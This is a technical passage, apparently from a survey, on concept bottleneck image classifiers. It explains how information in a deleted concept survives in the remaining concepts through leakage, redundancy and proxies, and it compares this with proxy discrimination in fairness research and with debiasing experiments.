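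Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin (2025), in *Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, use the word more broadly. They speak of leakage whenever relevant information doesn't support a decision, and they propose a measure called Irrelevant Concept Contribution. A simple calculation for a linear final layer illustrates the idea:

irrelevant share = Σ |w_kj s_j| over irrelevant concepts / Σ |w_kj s_j| over all concepts

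If "lake" contributes 1.2 to the waterbird score and "webbed feet" contributes 0.6, the share from irrelevant concepts is two thirds. Someone has to judge which concepts are irrelevant, just as a user does before deleting one. Deleting "lake" would reduce the share to zero even if "webbed feet" still carried information about water, so we can't tell from the share whether the deletion succeeded.

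### A test with concepts that should be useless

Debole and colleagues developed a measure that doesn't depend on how the model's own final layer was trained. They sort the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the class, weakest first. For each number ℓ, they train one linear classifier on the true values of the first ℓ concepts and another on the model's scores for them. The gap is the second classifier's F1 score minus the first's. Leakage is the average gap, with negative gaps counted as zero, divided by the largest value that average could take:

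leakage = average of max(gap_ℓ, 0) / (1 − average F1 with true values)

If the true values give an average F1 of 0.6 and the scores give an F1 that is 0.2 higher at every step, leakage is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5.

Shapes3d is the clearest example because only "red object" and "pill shaped object" define the class. These two concepts should come last in the order, so a classifier that does well without them must be getting its information from scores that should be nearly useless, such as the one for "blue wall".

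| Model | Source of concept labels | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | existing labels | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| LaBo | CLIP | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Label-free CBM | CLIP | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| VLG-CBM | Grounding-DINO | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| Simple baseline | LLaVA | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.02 |

The standard CBM leaks too, so reliable labels don't prevent the problem. On CelebA, it leaked most through "big lips" and "bald".

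The baseline's 0.99 on CelebA probably comes from how its training images were labeled. Debole and colleagues told LLaVA the class of every training image before asking about its concepts, and on CelebA the class is the person's gender. If that influenced LLaVA's answers about concepts such as pale skin, the labels carried information about gender, and the neurons learned to reproduce it.

The low leakage values on CUB are weak evidence that the neurons measure what their names say. The true attributes are enough to identify the species, so the models' concept scores can't predict it much better. A set of neurons with all their names scrambled could also have zero leakage. Debole and colleagues warn that models with poor classification accuracy will show little leakage, and on CUB accuracy and leakage were almost perfectly correlated (0.97).

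Their disentanglement score separates the models on CUB much more clearly. They train a second model, such as a random forest, to predict the true concepts from the neurons' scores, and record how much each neuron helps with each concept. If P_ij is the share of neuron i's usefulness that goes to concept j, and there are k concepts, then

disentanglement of neuron i = 1 + Σ_j P_ij log_k P_ij

The score is 1 for a neuron that helps to predict only one concept and 0 for a neuron that helps equally with all of them. On CUB, the standard CBM averaged 0.75 and Label-free CBM 0.19. With 112 concepts, a neuron that scored 0.75 would be about as spread out as one divided evenly among 3 concepts, and a neuron that scored 0.19 would be about as spread out as one divided evenly among 46. Some of the spread is unavoidable because bird attributes occur together, but this applies equally to the standard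 CBM. A neuron that outputs mostly noise would also score low, since it would be slightly useful for every concept. Deleting a neuron from this Label-free CBM would therefore be a much less precise edit than the neuron's name suggests.

### The shuffled-concept test

Park tested for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training images to make the concepts meaningless. A photograph of a bicycle, for example, might get the labels of a tulip. He left the class labels unchanged, retrained each model and measured its classification accuracy. A model that classifies images through the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than chance, which is 1% on CIFAR-100.

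| Model on CIFAR-100 | Real concept labels | Shuffled concept labels |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Class CBM | 65.5% | 1.0% |
| Hard CBM | 62.0% | 1.0% |
| Stochastic CBM | 64.3% | 5.0% |
| Label-free CBM | 64.8% | 65.3% |

Label-free CBM did as well with meaningless concepts as with real ones. On CIFAR-10, it also stayed almost as accurate as before.

This is less mysterious than it sounds. Each concept score is a weighted sum of the backbone's features, and shuffling the labels changes the weights but leaves the features intact. Suppose V is the best linear classifier on the features themselves. If there are at least as many independent neurons as features, some final layer W_F satisfies

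W_F W_c f(x) = V f(x)

for every image, whatever the neurons are called. The final layer simply undoes the bottleneck. With fewer neurons it can't recover everything, but many arbitrary mixtures of good features still contain plenty of information about the class. Label-free CBM had 892 concepts on CIFAR-100, which is a lot of mixtures. Debole and colleagues similarly suggest that long concept lists help accuracy because they let more information about the class through.

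A hard CBM passes only a 0 or 1 for each concept to its final layer. After shuffling, the images don't predict the labels, so the model's best guess for a concept is the same for every image and the final layer learns nothing from it. Label-free CBM's training objective prevents a neuron from giving every image the same score. It standardises the scores, so even arbitrary differences between images reach the final layer on the same scale as meaningful ones.

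*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) finds that leakage still occurs with binary scores, though more weakly. A "webbed feet" neuron that can only output 0 or 1 can still output 1 for an image of a lake where no feet are visible.

Park's result shows that good classification accuracy isn't evidence that Label-free CBM's neurons are meaningful. It doesn't show that the neurons are meaningless in normal use. Label-free CBM normally filters out neurons with low similarity to CLIP, but Park had to switch off this filter for the test because it would have removed every concept.

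In a second test, Park replaced the models' concept scores with the correct values, a few concepts at a time. This should help a model that relies on what the concepts mean. On CIFAR-10, the hard CBM improved from 86.8% to 89.3% after 50 corrections, while Label-free CBM fell from 86.7% to 77.8%. This evidence is weaker than the first test's. The "correct" values were yes-or-no labels from CLIP, and Park converted each one into the average score of training images with the same label. That removes leaked information but also legitimate detail, such as whether a lake fills the picture or is barely visible. Label-free CBM's final layer had also never been trained on such scores.

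### What filters and sparsity can prevent

The filter that Park switched off guards against neurons unrelated to CLIP's scores, but it is much less useful against leakage. A neuron can match CLIP's scores for "webbed feet" well and still respond to water, especially if CLIP also responds to water.

A sparse final layer should limit leakage, because undoing the bottleneck usually takes many weights and a sparse layer might let each class use only ten of 892 neurons. Debole and colleagues cite work suggesting that sparsity can help. But the normal sparsity penalty didn't prevent leakage in Park's shuffled test, which used the official implementation of Label-free CBM. The penalty doesn't fix the number of weights, so the model may have used more of them when the concepts were meaningless.

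Bénard and colleagues tested sparsity more directly by adding irrelevant concepts with leakage built in. In one version, each added concept's score was the square of a real concept's score, plus noise. They limited the models to about ten concepts per class. The linear model selected 17% of the irrelevant concepts on Waterbirds, 26% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on RESISC-45, a collection of aerial photographs. Their Hoeffding model selected 14%, 5% and 27%. CLIP's scores are normally positive, so squaring them keeps the images in the same order, and a linear layer can use the copy almost as well as the original. Sparsity limits how many neurons a class can use, but it doesn't favour neurons that measure what their names say.

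More encouragingly, Schoen and colleagues report that models can match the best classification accuracy on common datasets using only relevant concepts that contribute positively to the decision. Accuracy and relevance therefore do not always conflict. This result does not establish whether the scores for those concepts contain only relevant information.

Some researchers doubt that leakage is a serious problem. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that the evidence of harm to interpretability is often inconclusive. Debole and colleagues also note that leakage has sometimes made models more robust when users correct concept scores. If nobody intends to edit a model, extra information in the scores may be acceptable for the sake of accuracy. But the argument is less convincing for deletion, which relies on each neuron carrying little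 besides its own concept.

### Which concepts do best and worst

Concept neurons fail most clearly when the concept can't be seen in a photograph, such as a call or a song. Names containing a negative are also risky. In the CLIP-based models that Debole and colleagues trained on faces, "no beard" was among the most entangled concepts, along with "goatee" and "smiling". This may be because CLIP learned to match phrases to pictures of what they mention, and "no beard" contains the word "beard".

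Small body parts are difficult too, but results on CUB depend heavily on the method. CLIP's labels for the 112 bird attributes had a precision of 53%, while Grounding-DINO, which has to draw a box around what it finds, reached 97%. VLG-CBM, which learned from Grounding-DINO's labels, scored 0.79 for concept accuracy, compared with 0.25 for Label-free CBM. The advantage disappeared on faces, where attributes such as "young" or "attractive" have no obvious place to put a box and Grounding-DINO's labels were slightly less precise than CLIP's.

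Debole and colleagues expect better results for concepts that closely match phrases in the pretrained model's training data, such as hair colours and eyeglasses. Large pieces of scenery should also do well, both for that reason and because CLIP compares a phrase with the whole picture, though none of these studies measured this directly. If a user wanted to remove a background shortcut, the "lake" neuron would probably be fairly accurate, so deleting it would remove roughly what the user intended. However, the "webbed feet" neuron, which the user wants to keep, would be more likely to also encode information about the lake.

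## Why can deleted information survive in the remaining concepts?

Deleting "lake" removes one score from the final layer's input, but the model still computes every other concept score from the same backbone features. If those scores are enough to predict the "lake" score, the final layer can still use that information. Whether it does depends on how long the concept list is, how strongly the concepts correlate, and whether anyone refits the final layer.

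### When the other concepts add up to the deleted one

Let e be CLIP's vector for an image, also called the image embedding. If the text vectors of the concept names are the rows of a matrix T, the concept scores are

s = T e

Take a tiny embedding with only two numbers, e₁ and e₂, and three concepts:

lake = e₁

webbed feet = e₂

reeds = e₁ + e₂

The unedited model computes waterbird = 1.5 × lake + 1.0 × webbed feet. After a user deletes "lake", the final layer can still get the lake score by subtracting "webbed feet" from "reeds". Refitting can therefore produce

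waterbird = 1.5 × reeds − 0.5 × webbed feet

which gives every photograph the same score as before. The deletion has changed no predictions, and it has made the explanation worse, since webbed feet now appear to count against waterbirds.

The same thing works for any number of concepts. Let T₋ be T without the deleted rows. If the remaining rows span the same space, each deleted row is a weighted sum of remaining ones, so there is a matrix A with T = A T₋. It follows that

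W_F T e = (W_F A) T₋ e

and W_F A is a final layer for the shortened list that reproduces the old class scores exactly. A dense refit without a penalty chooses from the same set of classifiers as before the deletion, so its best solution makes the same predictions.

CLIP embeddings often have 512 dimensions, in which case T has at most 512 linearly independent rows. In a list of 2,000 concepts, at least 1,488 are then redundant, because their rows are linear combinations of the others. Deleting 50 concepts leaves 1,950, which will normally still span the whole space, so the deletion may remove no information. A user would have to delete 1,489 concepts, leaving only 511, before the number of concepts alone guaranteed that some information was lost.

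The argument depends on concept scores being linear in the features, the remaining rows spanning the space, and the refitted layer having no limit on how many weights it can use. The second condition can fail when the concept list is short. Oikarinen and colleagues had only 211 concepts for the birds in CUB and a backbone with 512 features, so each concept can add a direction that no combination of the others supplies.

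The rows may also barely span the space. If "reeds" were 0.01 × e₁ + e₂, the final layer would have to compute lake = 100 × (reeds − webbed feet). Even a mild penalty on weights would discourage this solution, which would also multiply any small error in the scores by 100.

### Bottlenecks made of random words

If the span of the concepts matters more than their meaning, nonsense concepts should classify well as long as there are enough of them. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this on CUB in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* by comparing attributes written by GPT-3 with phrases of one to five words drawn at random from the English vocabulary. With 512 concepts, the random phrases did as well as GPT-3's attributes. With 256 they did only slightly worse, and with 64 their accuracy fell sharply.

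Yan and colleagues suggest that CLIP's vectors for random phrases are nearly orthogonal, and that 512 of them therefore preserve all the information in a 512-number embedding. The vectors only need to be linearly independent to preserve it exactly, but nearly orthogonal ones also avoid the huge weights in the last example.

Another test used a list in which every concept was one to three random colours followed by "wings". These phrases have similar vectors, so even a long list of them loses information. Deletion may therefore help somewhat when a list consists mostly of closely related bird attributes and has only a few scenery words, because deleting all the scenery words could remove a direction that the bird attributes barely cover.

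Another of their results is closer to an actual deletion. Cutting the CUB list from 512 attributes to 128 did little harm to accuracy, even when they chose the attributes to keep with simple methods. So after refitting, a quarter of the list can still carry most of the information about the species. They didn't check what happened to information about any particular deleted attribute.

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, call the underlying fault the "linearity problem". A linear final layer can undo linear concept neurons, as in Park's shuffled-concept test. On ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, Tapli and colleagues' linear CBMs reached more than 85% accuracy whether the concepts were random strings such as "yeoxs" or words from a Wikipedia page on Roman law.

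The CBM-Suite framework puts a ReLU, a non-linear step that replaces negative numbers with zero, between two layers of the concept encoder, which computes concept scores. The final layer can then no longer undo the encoder by multiplying matrices. With this change, models reached 82% accuracy on ImageNet100 with relevant concepts and about 25 points less with irrelevant ones. Even the irrelevant concepts must therefore have let the model classify more than half the images correctly.

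There is reason to expect this, because the encoder learns to imitate the scores of another image-and-text model, and those scores are linear in that model's image embedding. If the encoder imitated them perfectly, the rank argument would apply again, with the other model's embedding as e. The ReLU also doesn't remove ordinary correlations, such as the one between lakes and reeds.

### How far a sparse final layer helps

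A sparse final layer leaves few weights for rebuilding a deleted concept. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, worked out how the number of concepts limits the reconstruction. They consider k concept neurons with random weights on d features, and ask how well a linear layer on top can imitate a classifier that has weights w on the features themselves. For k below d, the expected squared error is at most

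λ (1 − k/d) ‖w‖²

where λ is the largest variance of the features in any direction. For k of at least d, the error is zero. The factor 1 − k/d appears because k random directions capture, on average, a share k/d of the squared length of w. With 256 random concepts and 512 features, the bound is half what it would be with none.

They then propose a measure called the number of effective concepts, or NEC:

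NEC = number of nonzero weights in W_F / number of classes

Comparing models at the same low NEC should show whether a few concepts carry useful information or whether accuracy comes from combining hundreds of arbitrary ones. The theorem motivates this measure but doesn't fully justify it, because k in the theorem is the total number of concepts, whereas a sparse layer with an NEC of 5 can use the best five concepts for each class from a list of thousands.

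Most of the results are encouraging. The table gives accuracy with five weights per class for untrained random neurons, Label-free CBM, and the paper's own method, VLG-CBM.

| Images and backbone | Random neurons | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.6% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100, CLIP | 29.5% | 56.5% | 65.7% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.0% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| CUB, CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
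| CUB, network trained on CUB | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |

With a CLIP backbone, random neurons do much worse than VLG-CBM, so five weights are too few to undo the bottleneck. But in the last row, random neurons beat Label-free CBM by 15 points. That backbone had already learned to recognise the same 200 species, and its features probably separate them so well that a few arbitrary mixtures of those features are enough to tell the species apart. If a backbone learned from photographs with a background shortcut, a few neurons might reveal the background just as easily.

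A low NEC limits how many concepts can replace a deleted one, but a single good replacement may be enough. If a user deletes "lake" but "pond" is still on the list, "pond" can replace it and take up only one of the five places.

### When refitting shifts weight to a correlated concept

A deleted concept can affect the refitted weights even if the list is short and no combination of concepts reproduces it. Suppose "webbed feet" is the core concept and "lake" the spurious one, both with standardised scores and with a correlation of 0.6 in the training images. The class score that the model should learn is

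y = 0.5 × feet + 1.0 × lake + noise

To see what happens without "lake", split it into a part that follows "webbed feet" and a remainder u that has no correlation with it. With standardised scores, the correlation is also the slope, so

lake = 0.6 × feet + u

Substituting this into the first equation gives

y = 0.5 × feet + 1.0 × (0.6 × feet + u) + noise = 1.1 × feet + (u + noise)

Least squares gives the weight that makes the error uncorrelated with "feet". The error u + noise is uncorrelated with "feet", so the refitted weight is 1.1. In general, the refitted weight is the core concept's weight plus the spurious concept's weight times the correlation between the two concepts. Statisticians call the added term omitted-variable bias.

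The larger weight isn't always a problem. If the correlation exists only because birds with webbed feet tend to sit on lakes, and the neuron measures feet accurately, its score stays the same when the bird moves to a lawn. The model just relies more on a legitimate concept. The larger weight is a problem if the neuron itself responds to water. For example, its score might be 0.8 × actual feet + 0.6 × water, with feet and water independent. An accurate "lake" score would also have a correlation of 0.6 with this neuron, so the refitted weight is again 1.1. The table shows how much the class score changes when water or actual feet increase by one standard deviation.

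| Model | Weight on "webbed feet" | Effect of water | Effect of actual feet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| "Lake" pruned | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| "Lake" deleted, final layer refitted | 1.1 | 0.66 | 0.88 |

Pruning leaves some of the effect of water, and refitting more than doubles that remaining effect. The effect of feet increases by the same factor, because only one concept is left and refitting can therefore change only one weight.

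With more concepts, the model can end up giving more weight to the background than to the bird. Suppose it also has "reeds", which has a correlation of 0.9 with "lake" and an original weight of 0. For simplicity, suppose "webbed feet" is now uncorrelated with both. After "lake" is deleted, "webbed feet" keeps its weight of 0.5 and the weight of "reeds" rises to 0.9, so a concept that the model had ignored now has almost twice the weight of the one that describes the bird.

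These figures assume least squares, a linear relationship and no penalty. Training a classifier with cross-entropy would give different numbers, though usually a shift in the same direction, and a sparsity penalty would shrink them. If the user prunes concepts without retraining, the remaining weights don't change.

### Many weak proxies add up

Deleted information can survive in proxy concepts, which are remaining concepts whose scores correlate with the deleted concept's score. A user can look for strong proxies such as "pond", but weak proxies are harder to find and together can matter just as much.

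Let z be the standardised score of the deleted concept, and suppose n remaining concepts each have a correlation r with it:

xᵢ = r z + √(1 − r²) εᵢ

The noise terms εᵢ are independent and have variance 1. Averaging the n scores keeps the signal r z and reduces the variance of the noise to (1 − r²)/n. The average is the best linear combination here, since all the proxies are equally good. The share of z's variance that it recovers is the signal's share of the total:

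r² / (r² + (1 − r²)/n) = n r² / (1 − r² + n r²)

| Correlation of each proxy | n = 1 | n = 5 | n = 10 | n = 30 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Remaining concepts that are each weakly correlated with a deleted concept can together recover most of its information. If each has a correlation of 0.3 with the deleted concept, one recovers 9% of its variance, ten recover half, and a hundred recover 91%.

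A user who reads the weights would have trouble noticing this. If "lake" had a weight of 1.0 before the deletion, least squares adds r / (1 − r² + n r²) to the weight of each proxy, where n is the number of proxies and r is each one's correlation with "lake". With a hundred proxies and a correlation of 0.3, each weight increases by only 0.03, but together the proxies restore 91% of the effect that "lake" had.

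In the same example, the hundred small weights add up to 3.0, so their sparsity penalty is three times that of the single weight they replace. One proxy with a correlation of 0.9 would have a penalty of only 0.9 and bring back 81% of the effect. A sparse layer will therefore tend to drop the weak proxies and keep a few strong ones. But 30 weights per class, roughly what Label-free CBM allows, could still recover three quarters of the variance from proxies with a correlation of 0.3, if the class used all of them for this.

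The weakest assumption is the independent noise. Concepts such as "duck", "swan" and "goose" probably go wrong on the same photographs, and averaging can't remove an error that they share. If the noise terms have a correlation of 0.2 with each other, then even an unlimited number of proxies with r = 0.3 recovers only 33%:

0.09 / (0.09 + 0.91 × 0.2) = 0.33

The true figure could be higher if some other concept measures the shared error, because the final layer can then subtract it.

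Real models rely on many small contributions. In *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Label-free CBM to recognise 200 activities. For a photograph of someone frying food, the largest contributions came from sensible concepts, including "a stove", "a kitchen" and "an oven". But 332 concepts contributed, and the smallest 307 contributions added up to about as much as the largest eight. When Tong and colleagues kept only the top 25 concepts, the prediction changed from "frying" to "cooking".

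Srivastava and colleagues found the same on a larger scale. In models trained on CUB without a limit on NEC, keeping only the five largest weights for each class changed 49% of Label-free CBM's predictions and 81% of LaBo's. The small weights therefore affect many predictions, though neither experiment shows that they stand in for a deleted concept.

Removing the small contributions can greatly reduce accuracy. Tong and colleagues trained 15 models with different sparsity levels and cut-offs for including concepts. Accuracy was around 12% with an average of 31 nonzero contributions, but with an average of 804 it was close to the 44% of a classifier without a bottleneck.

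### Information that is present but unused

Information about a deleted concept is still present if someone can work out the concept from the remaining scores. The model uses that information only if it affects the class scores. In the "reeds" example, the information was present all along, but the model didn't use it until refitting gave "reeds" a weight.

*Measuring What Matters* reports such a case in a synthetic task where the researchers knew which concept was missing from the list. They found that a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number, "encodes the missing concept but makes little use of it".

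Debole and colleagues point out that a linear final layer may be unable to extract the information one concept carries about another when the two are related nonlinearly. For example, a concept's score might be very high or very low when there is a lake and near zero when there isn't. A decision tree could detect lakes from this score, but a linear layer might not, because the score may have no linear correlation with lakes.

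Tong and colleagues measured more directly how much a model uses unwanted information, in this case gender. They tested how well the gender of the person in a photograph could be predicted from the model's predicted activities, and how well it could be predicted from the true activities after adding enough random errors to match the model's performance. The difference, called bias amplification, was 8.68% for a classifier trained directly on CLIP's features and 8.19% for the CBM, even though most of the CBM's concepts had nothing to do with gender. Retraining after removing some of the more gendered concepts brought no improvement.

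### Predicting the deleted concept

The simplest test for surviving information is to train a new predictor to estimate the deleted concept's score from the remaining concept scores. Its performance on held-out images shows how much of the deleted concept is recoverable. The predictor should be linear to match what the final layer could do, and for a sparse model it should have a similar limit on the number of concepts it uses. The leakage measures in the previous section are related, but they compare scores with true concept labels and don't test whether a particular deleted concept can be recovered.

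In models that use raw CLIP scores, a researcher can check for surviving information without any images by trying to write the deleted concept's text vector as a weighted sum of the remaining concepts' vectors. If this works exactly, the remaining scores contain the deleted information for every possible image, although the size of the weights also matters.

In the Waterbirds training images, anyone who knows the type of bird can guess the background correctly 95% of the time. Accurate bird concepts will therefore predict "lake" very well even if they don't respond to water. The test should use images in which bird and background are independent, or only images of waterbirds. The prediction target should be a label for the actual background, if one exists, rather than the deleted neuron's score, which may have measured something else.

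The same predictor can help find proxies. Tong and colleagues trained their CBM to predict gender from its 1,976 concepts. The concepts with the highest weights for men included "a necktie" and "a football", but also "clay" and "a mat". Those for women included "a blouse" and "a nurse", but also "a goal" and "a mixer". A user who chose which concepts to delete by name alone would have removed the clothing but missed proxies such as "clay".

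### Swapping the background

To test whether the model uses the information, a researcher can cut a bird out of its photograph, paste it onto pictures of a lake and a forest floor, and compare the class scores. The bird is the same in both pictures, so any difference comes from the background or the pasting. Comparing scores for the same bird on two different lakes gives an idea of how much the pasting and ordinary variation between backgrounds contribute.

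With a linear final layer, the result also shows which concepts are responsible. When the background changes from forest to lake, the gap between the two class scores changes by

Σ_j (w_waterbird,j − w_landbird,j) × (s_j on the lake − s_j in the forest)

If the "webbed feet" score is 0.5 higher on the lake and the two weights differ by 1.2, that concept alone moves the decision by 0.6 towards "waterbird". The sum also includes weak proxies whose individual contributions are too small to notice.

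If the actual class scores change by more than this sum, the model also uses a path that bypasses its concepts, such as the residual predictor in Post-hoc CBM. Predicting the deleted concept from the remaining concept scores would not reveal that path.

Srivastava and colleagues ran a simpler test, without deleting any concepts. They tested a standard network and a VLG-CBM with five concepts per class, both built for CUB, on Waterbirds, which pastes birds from CUB onto other backgrounds. Accuracy fell from 76.70% to 69.83% for the standard network and from 75.79% to 69.83% for the VLG-CBM. They reasonably present this as evidence that the bottleneck does no harm on unfamiliar images. The results also suggest that limiting the model to five concepts per class did little to reduce its sensitivity to the background, although some of the drop may come from the pasting.

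Swapping the background works for photographs of birds because a bird can be separated from its background along its outline. It is much harder to change a person's apparent gender in a photograph without changing anything else.

### The same problem in fairness research

Researchers who study discrimination met this problem in tabular data long before anyone deleted concepts from image classifiers. An approach known as "fairness through unawareness" tries to stop a lending model from using an applicant's sex by leaving out that column. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) calls this ineffective because other columns encode the same information. A name on a résumé can reveal gender by itself, and a browsing history can reveal it through a combination of entries. *Fairness-Aware Machine Learning*, an online textbook, explains that several weak proxies, each only slightly predictive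 of a sensitive attribute, may together predict it accurately.

Orange's *Why Removing Features Isn't Enough* (2023), a tutorial for a data analysis program, recommends checking whether information about a protected attribute remains by predicting the attribute from the other columns. Its example predicts sex with high accuracy and concludes that a model could still infer it. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* also considers whether the model uses the information. It counts part of a model as a proxy only if that part correlates closely with the protected attribute and has a causal influence on the model's behaviour.

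*What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) describes a test based on omitted variables. An auditor trains one model with the protected attribute and one without it, then compares the weights on a suspected proxy. In the example with feet and lakes, the weight on "webbed feet" would rise from 0.5 to 1.1. The same comparison is easy to make for a CBM, but a rise is only a reason to look more closely, since the weight on an accurate "webbed feet" neuron would rise too.

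Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi (2018), in *Eliminating Latent Discrimination*, train the model with the sensitive attribute and hide it only when the model makes decisions. During training, the attribute accounts for its own effect, so the other columns don't have to act as proxies for it. They prove that, for a class of models that includes logistic regression, the most accurate fair classifier makes the same decisions as the unrestricted one with the sensitive attribute set to zero for everyone and a constant added. They call a classifier fair if it treats people alike when they differ only in the sensitive attribute, and never reverses the unrestricted model's ranking of two people in the same group.

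For a CBM, this means training with "lake" on the concept list, then pruning "lake" and correcting the constant. The weight on "webbed feet" stays at 0.5. *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011) similarly proposes a way to eliminate proxy effects without banning correlated variables such as postcodes and credit scores, because banning them would reduce accuracy more.

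The comparison is limited because a lender's database records sex and occupation separately, so correcting the entry for sex doesn't change the one for occupation, while a CBM estimates every concept from the same picture. Hiding "lake" after training stops the other concepts from gaining weight, but it doesn't remove the influence that water already has on the "webbed feet" score, which is why pruning left an effect of 0.3 in the earlier table. And if the "lake" neuron measures lakes badly, it won't capture the background's whole effect during training, so other concepts will carry part of that effect from the start.

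*Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* (2025) revisits the usual scepticism about whether leaving an attribute out helps, partly because models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in fairness. Deleting a concept could help for a similar reason. By the rank argument, a classifier based on the background may still be available after "lake" is deleted. But if a classifier based on the bird fits the training images almost as well, making the background harder to reconstruct could be enough for a sparse refit to produce the bird-based one.

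## What happens when the model is retrained after a deletion?

After "lake" is deleted, retraining can shift its weight to "reeds" or to "webbed feet", depending on the training photographs. Waterbirds are nearly always on water in these photographs, so training does little to favour "webbed feet" over "reeds". Two groups have tested retraining after a deletion. Tong and colleagues deleted gendered concepts from a model that recognises activities, and retraining left it as biased as before. Enouen and Galhotra deleted scenery concepts from a model that recognises birds. Plain retraining helped a little, and retraining with the photographs reweighted using the deleted concepts' scores helped much more.

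### Measuring gender in predicted activities

Tong and colleagues used ImSitu, a collection of photographs labelled with what someone is doing. They kept the 20,792 photographs that show one of the 200 most common activities and are annotated with the person's gender. Men appear in 51.9% of these, but the more common gender in each activity accounts for 61.5% of its photographs on average, so gender is a weak clue to the activity.

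Their model is a simplified Label-free CBM that takes concept scores directly from CLIP and trains only the sparse final layer. GPT-3 generated the concepts, and 1,976 candidates remained after the first filters, mostly objects and places such as "kettle", "beach" and "soccer ball".

Their measure of bias, the bias amplification described in the previous section, comes from *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018). A separate network, the attacker, predicts each person's gender from the activity labels alone. Wang and colleagues tested it on equal numbers of men and women, so random guessing would score 50%.

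In their own ImSitu experiment, the attacker guessed gender correctly from the true activities 68.3% of the time. Adding random errors to match an ordinary network's F1 score of 40% lowered this to 56.5%. The attacker reached 76.9% using the network's actual predictions, an amplification of 20.5 points, so the network's errors were related to gender. The measurement may account for part of the gap, because the attacker received one true label per photograph but the network's scores for every activity, which contain more information. Tong and colleagues describe using predicted labels, which may partly explain their lower figures.

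Wang and colleagues also balanced the training photographs so that every activity showed as many men as women. Gender could then be predicted from the true labels with only 54.0% accuracy, close to chance, but amplification was 21.6 points, no better than before. They suspect that unlabelled features were responsible. For example, if children often appear in cooking scenes and more often with women than with men, a network can learn to associate children with cooking and then predict cooking too often for women. Researchers can't balance a feature they haven't labelled, and users of a concept bottleneck model similarly can't delete a feature that isn't on its concept list.

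### Deleting the most gendered concepts

Tong and colleagues had a language model rate how strongly each concept was associated with gender, then removed the 46 concepts with the highest ratings and retrained the final layer. To their surprise, bias did not decrease. They attribute this to the new weights leaking information about gender through other concepts.

We would expect this result from the rank argument in the previous section. The 46 deleted concepts are 2.3% of the candidates, and the remaining ones should still far outnumber the 512 dimensions of the CLIP embedding they are computed from. The final layer could therefore recover nearly all the information it had lost.

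The deletion was then tested without retraining, by keeping the old weights and setting the deleted concepts' scores to zero at test time. Bias amplification fell by about 0.3 points from 8.19%. Deleting the 50 concepts that best predicted gender, according to a model trained for that purpose, lowered it by about 0.5 points. Each deletion lowered accuracy by about 0.6 points.

These gains are very small. Tong and colleagues averaged five runs but do not report the spread, and in Wang and colleagues' ImSitu measurements the leakage figures alone varied by 0.2 to 0.7 points. The reductions are about 4% and 6% of the original bias, not much more than the share of concepts deleted. That would make sense if many concepts each carry a little information about gender. In the earlier frying example, hundreds of small contributions mattered together, and deleting a few obviously gendered objects would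 leave most of them in place.

### A top-k filter and an adversary

Tong and colleagues had more success with two methods that don't require anyone to pick out bad concepts. The first, a top-k filter, keeps the k highest concept scores for each photograph and sets the rest to zero before they reach the final layer. Suppose a photograph scores 0.24 for "a stove", 0.22 for "a kitchen", 0.19 for "a necktie" and 0.15 for "a beach". With k = 2, the final layer receives 0.24, 0.22, 0 and 0. A slightly raised score for "a necktie" then can't affect the prediction unless the necktie is among the most prominent things in the picture.

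With k = 30, the model reached 37.5% accuracy, compared with around 12% for a sparse model averaging 31 concept contributions. But the filter selects a different 30 concepts for each photograph, so the model as a whole can still use much of the list, and someone looking for spurious concepts would have nearly as much to read as before.

The second method is adversarial debiasing, which Wang and colleagues had applied to ordinary networks. An adversary learns to guess gender from the model's class scores while the final layer learns to classify activities and to make the adversary fail. The final layer minimises

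classification loss − β × adversary's loss

The adversary's loss is high when it predicts gender poorly, so subtracting it pushes the final layer to make gender harder to predict. A larger β gives this goal more weight relative to accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | Bias amplification | Accuracy with adversary | Bias amplification with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on CLIP features, no bottleneck | 44.10% | 8.68% | 42.83% | 7.21% |
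| CBM with sparse final layer | 41.51% | 8.19% | 40.06% | 6.87% |
| CBM with top-k filter | 43.35% | 7.84% | 42.69% | 6.29% |

The filter and the adversary together lowered the CBM's bias amplification from 8.19% to 6.29%, with slightly higher accuracy than the sparse model. This is a 23% reduction relative to the sparse CBM. Tong and colleagues report a 28% reduction, which is relative to the classifier without a bottleneck. Most of the bias remains by either measure. Wang and colleagues removed about two thirds of the bias from their ImSitu network, but they fine-tuned the whole network, while Tong and colleagues changed only the final layer and left CLIP unchanged.

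An adversary has two advantages over deletion. It can change a concept's weight for one activity without changing it for another, and it can act on concepts whose names have nothing to do with gender. For "frying", the concepts that gained the most influence were clearly connected to frying, while "a kitchen timer", which fits "cooking" just as well, lost influence. Some concepts unrelated to frying also had large changes, so the edited model isn't necessarily easier to explain.

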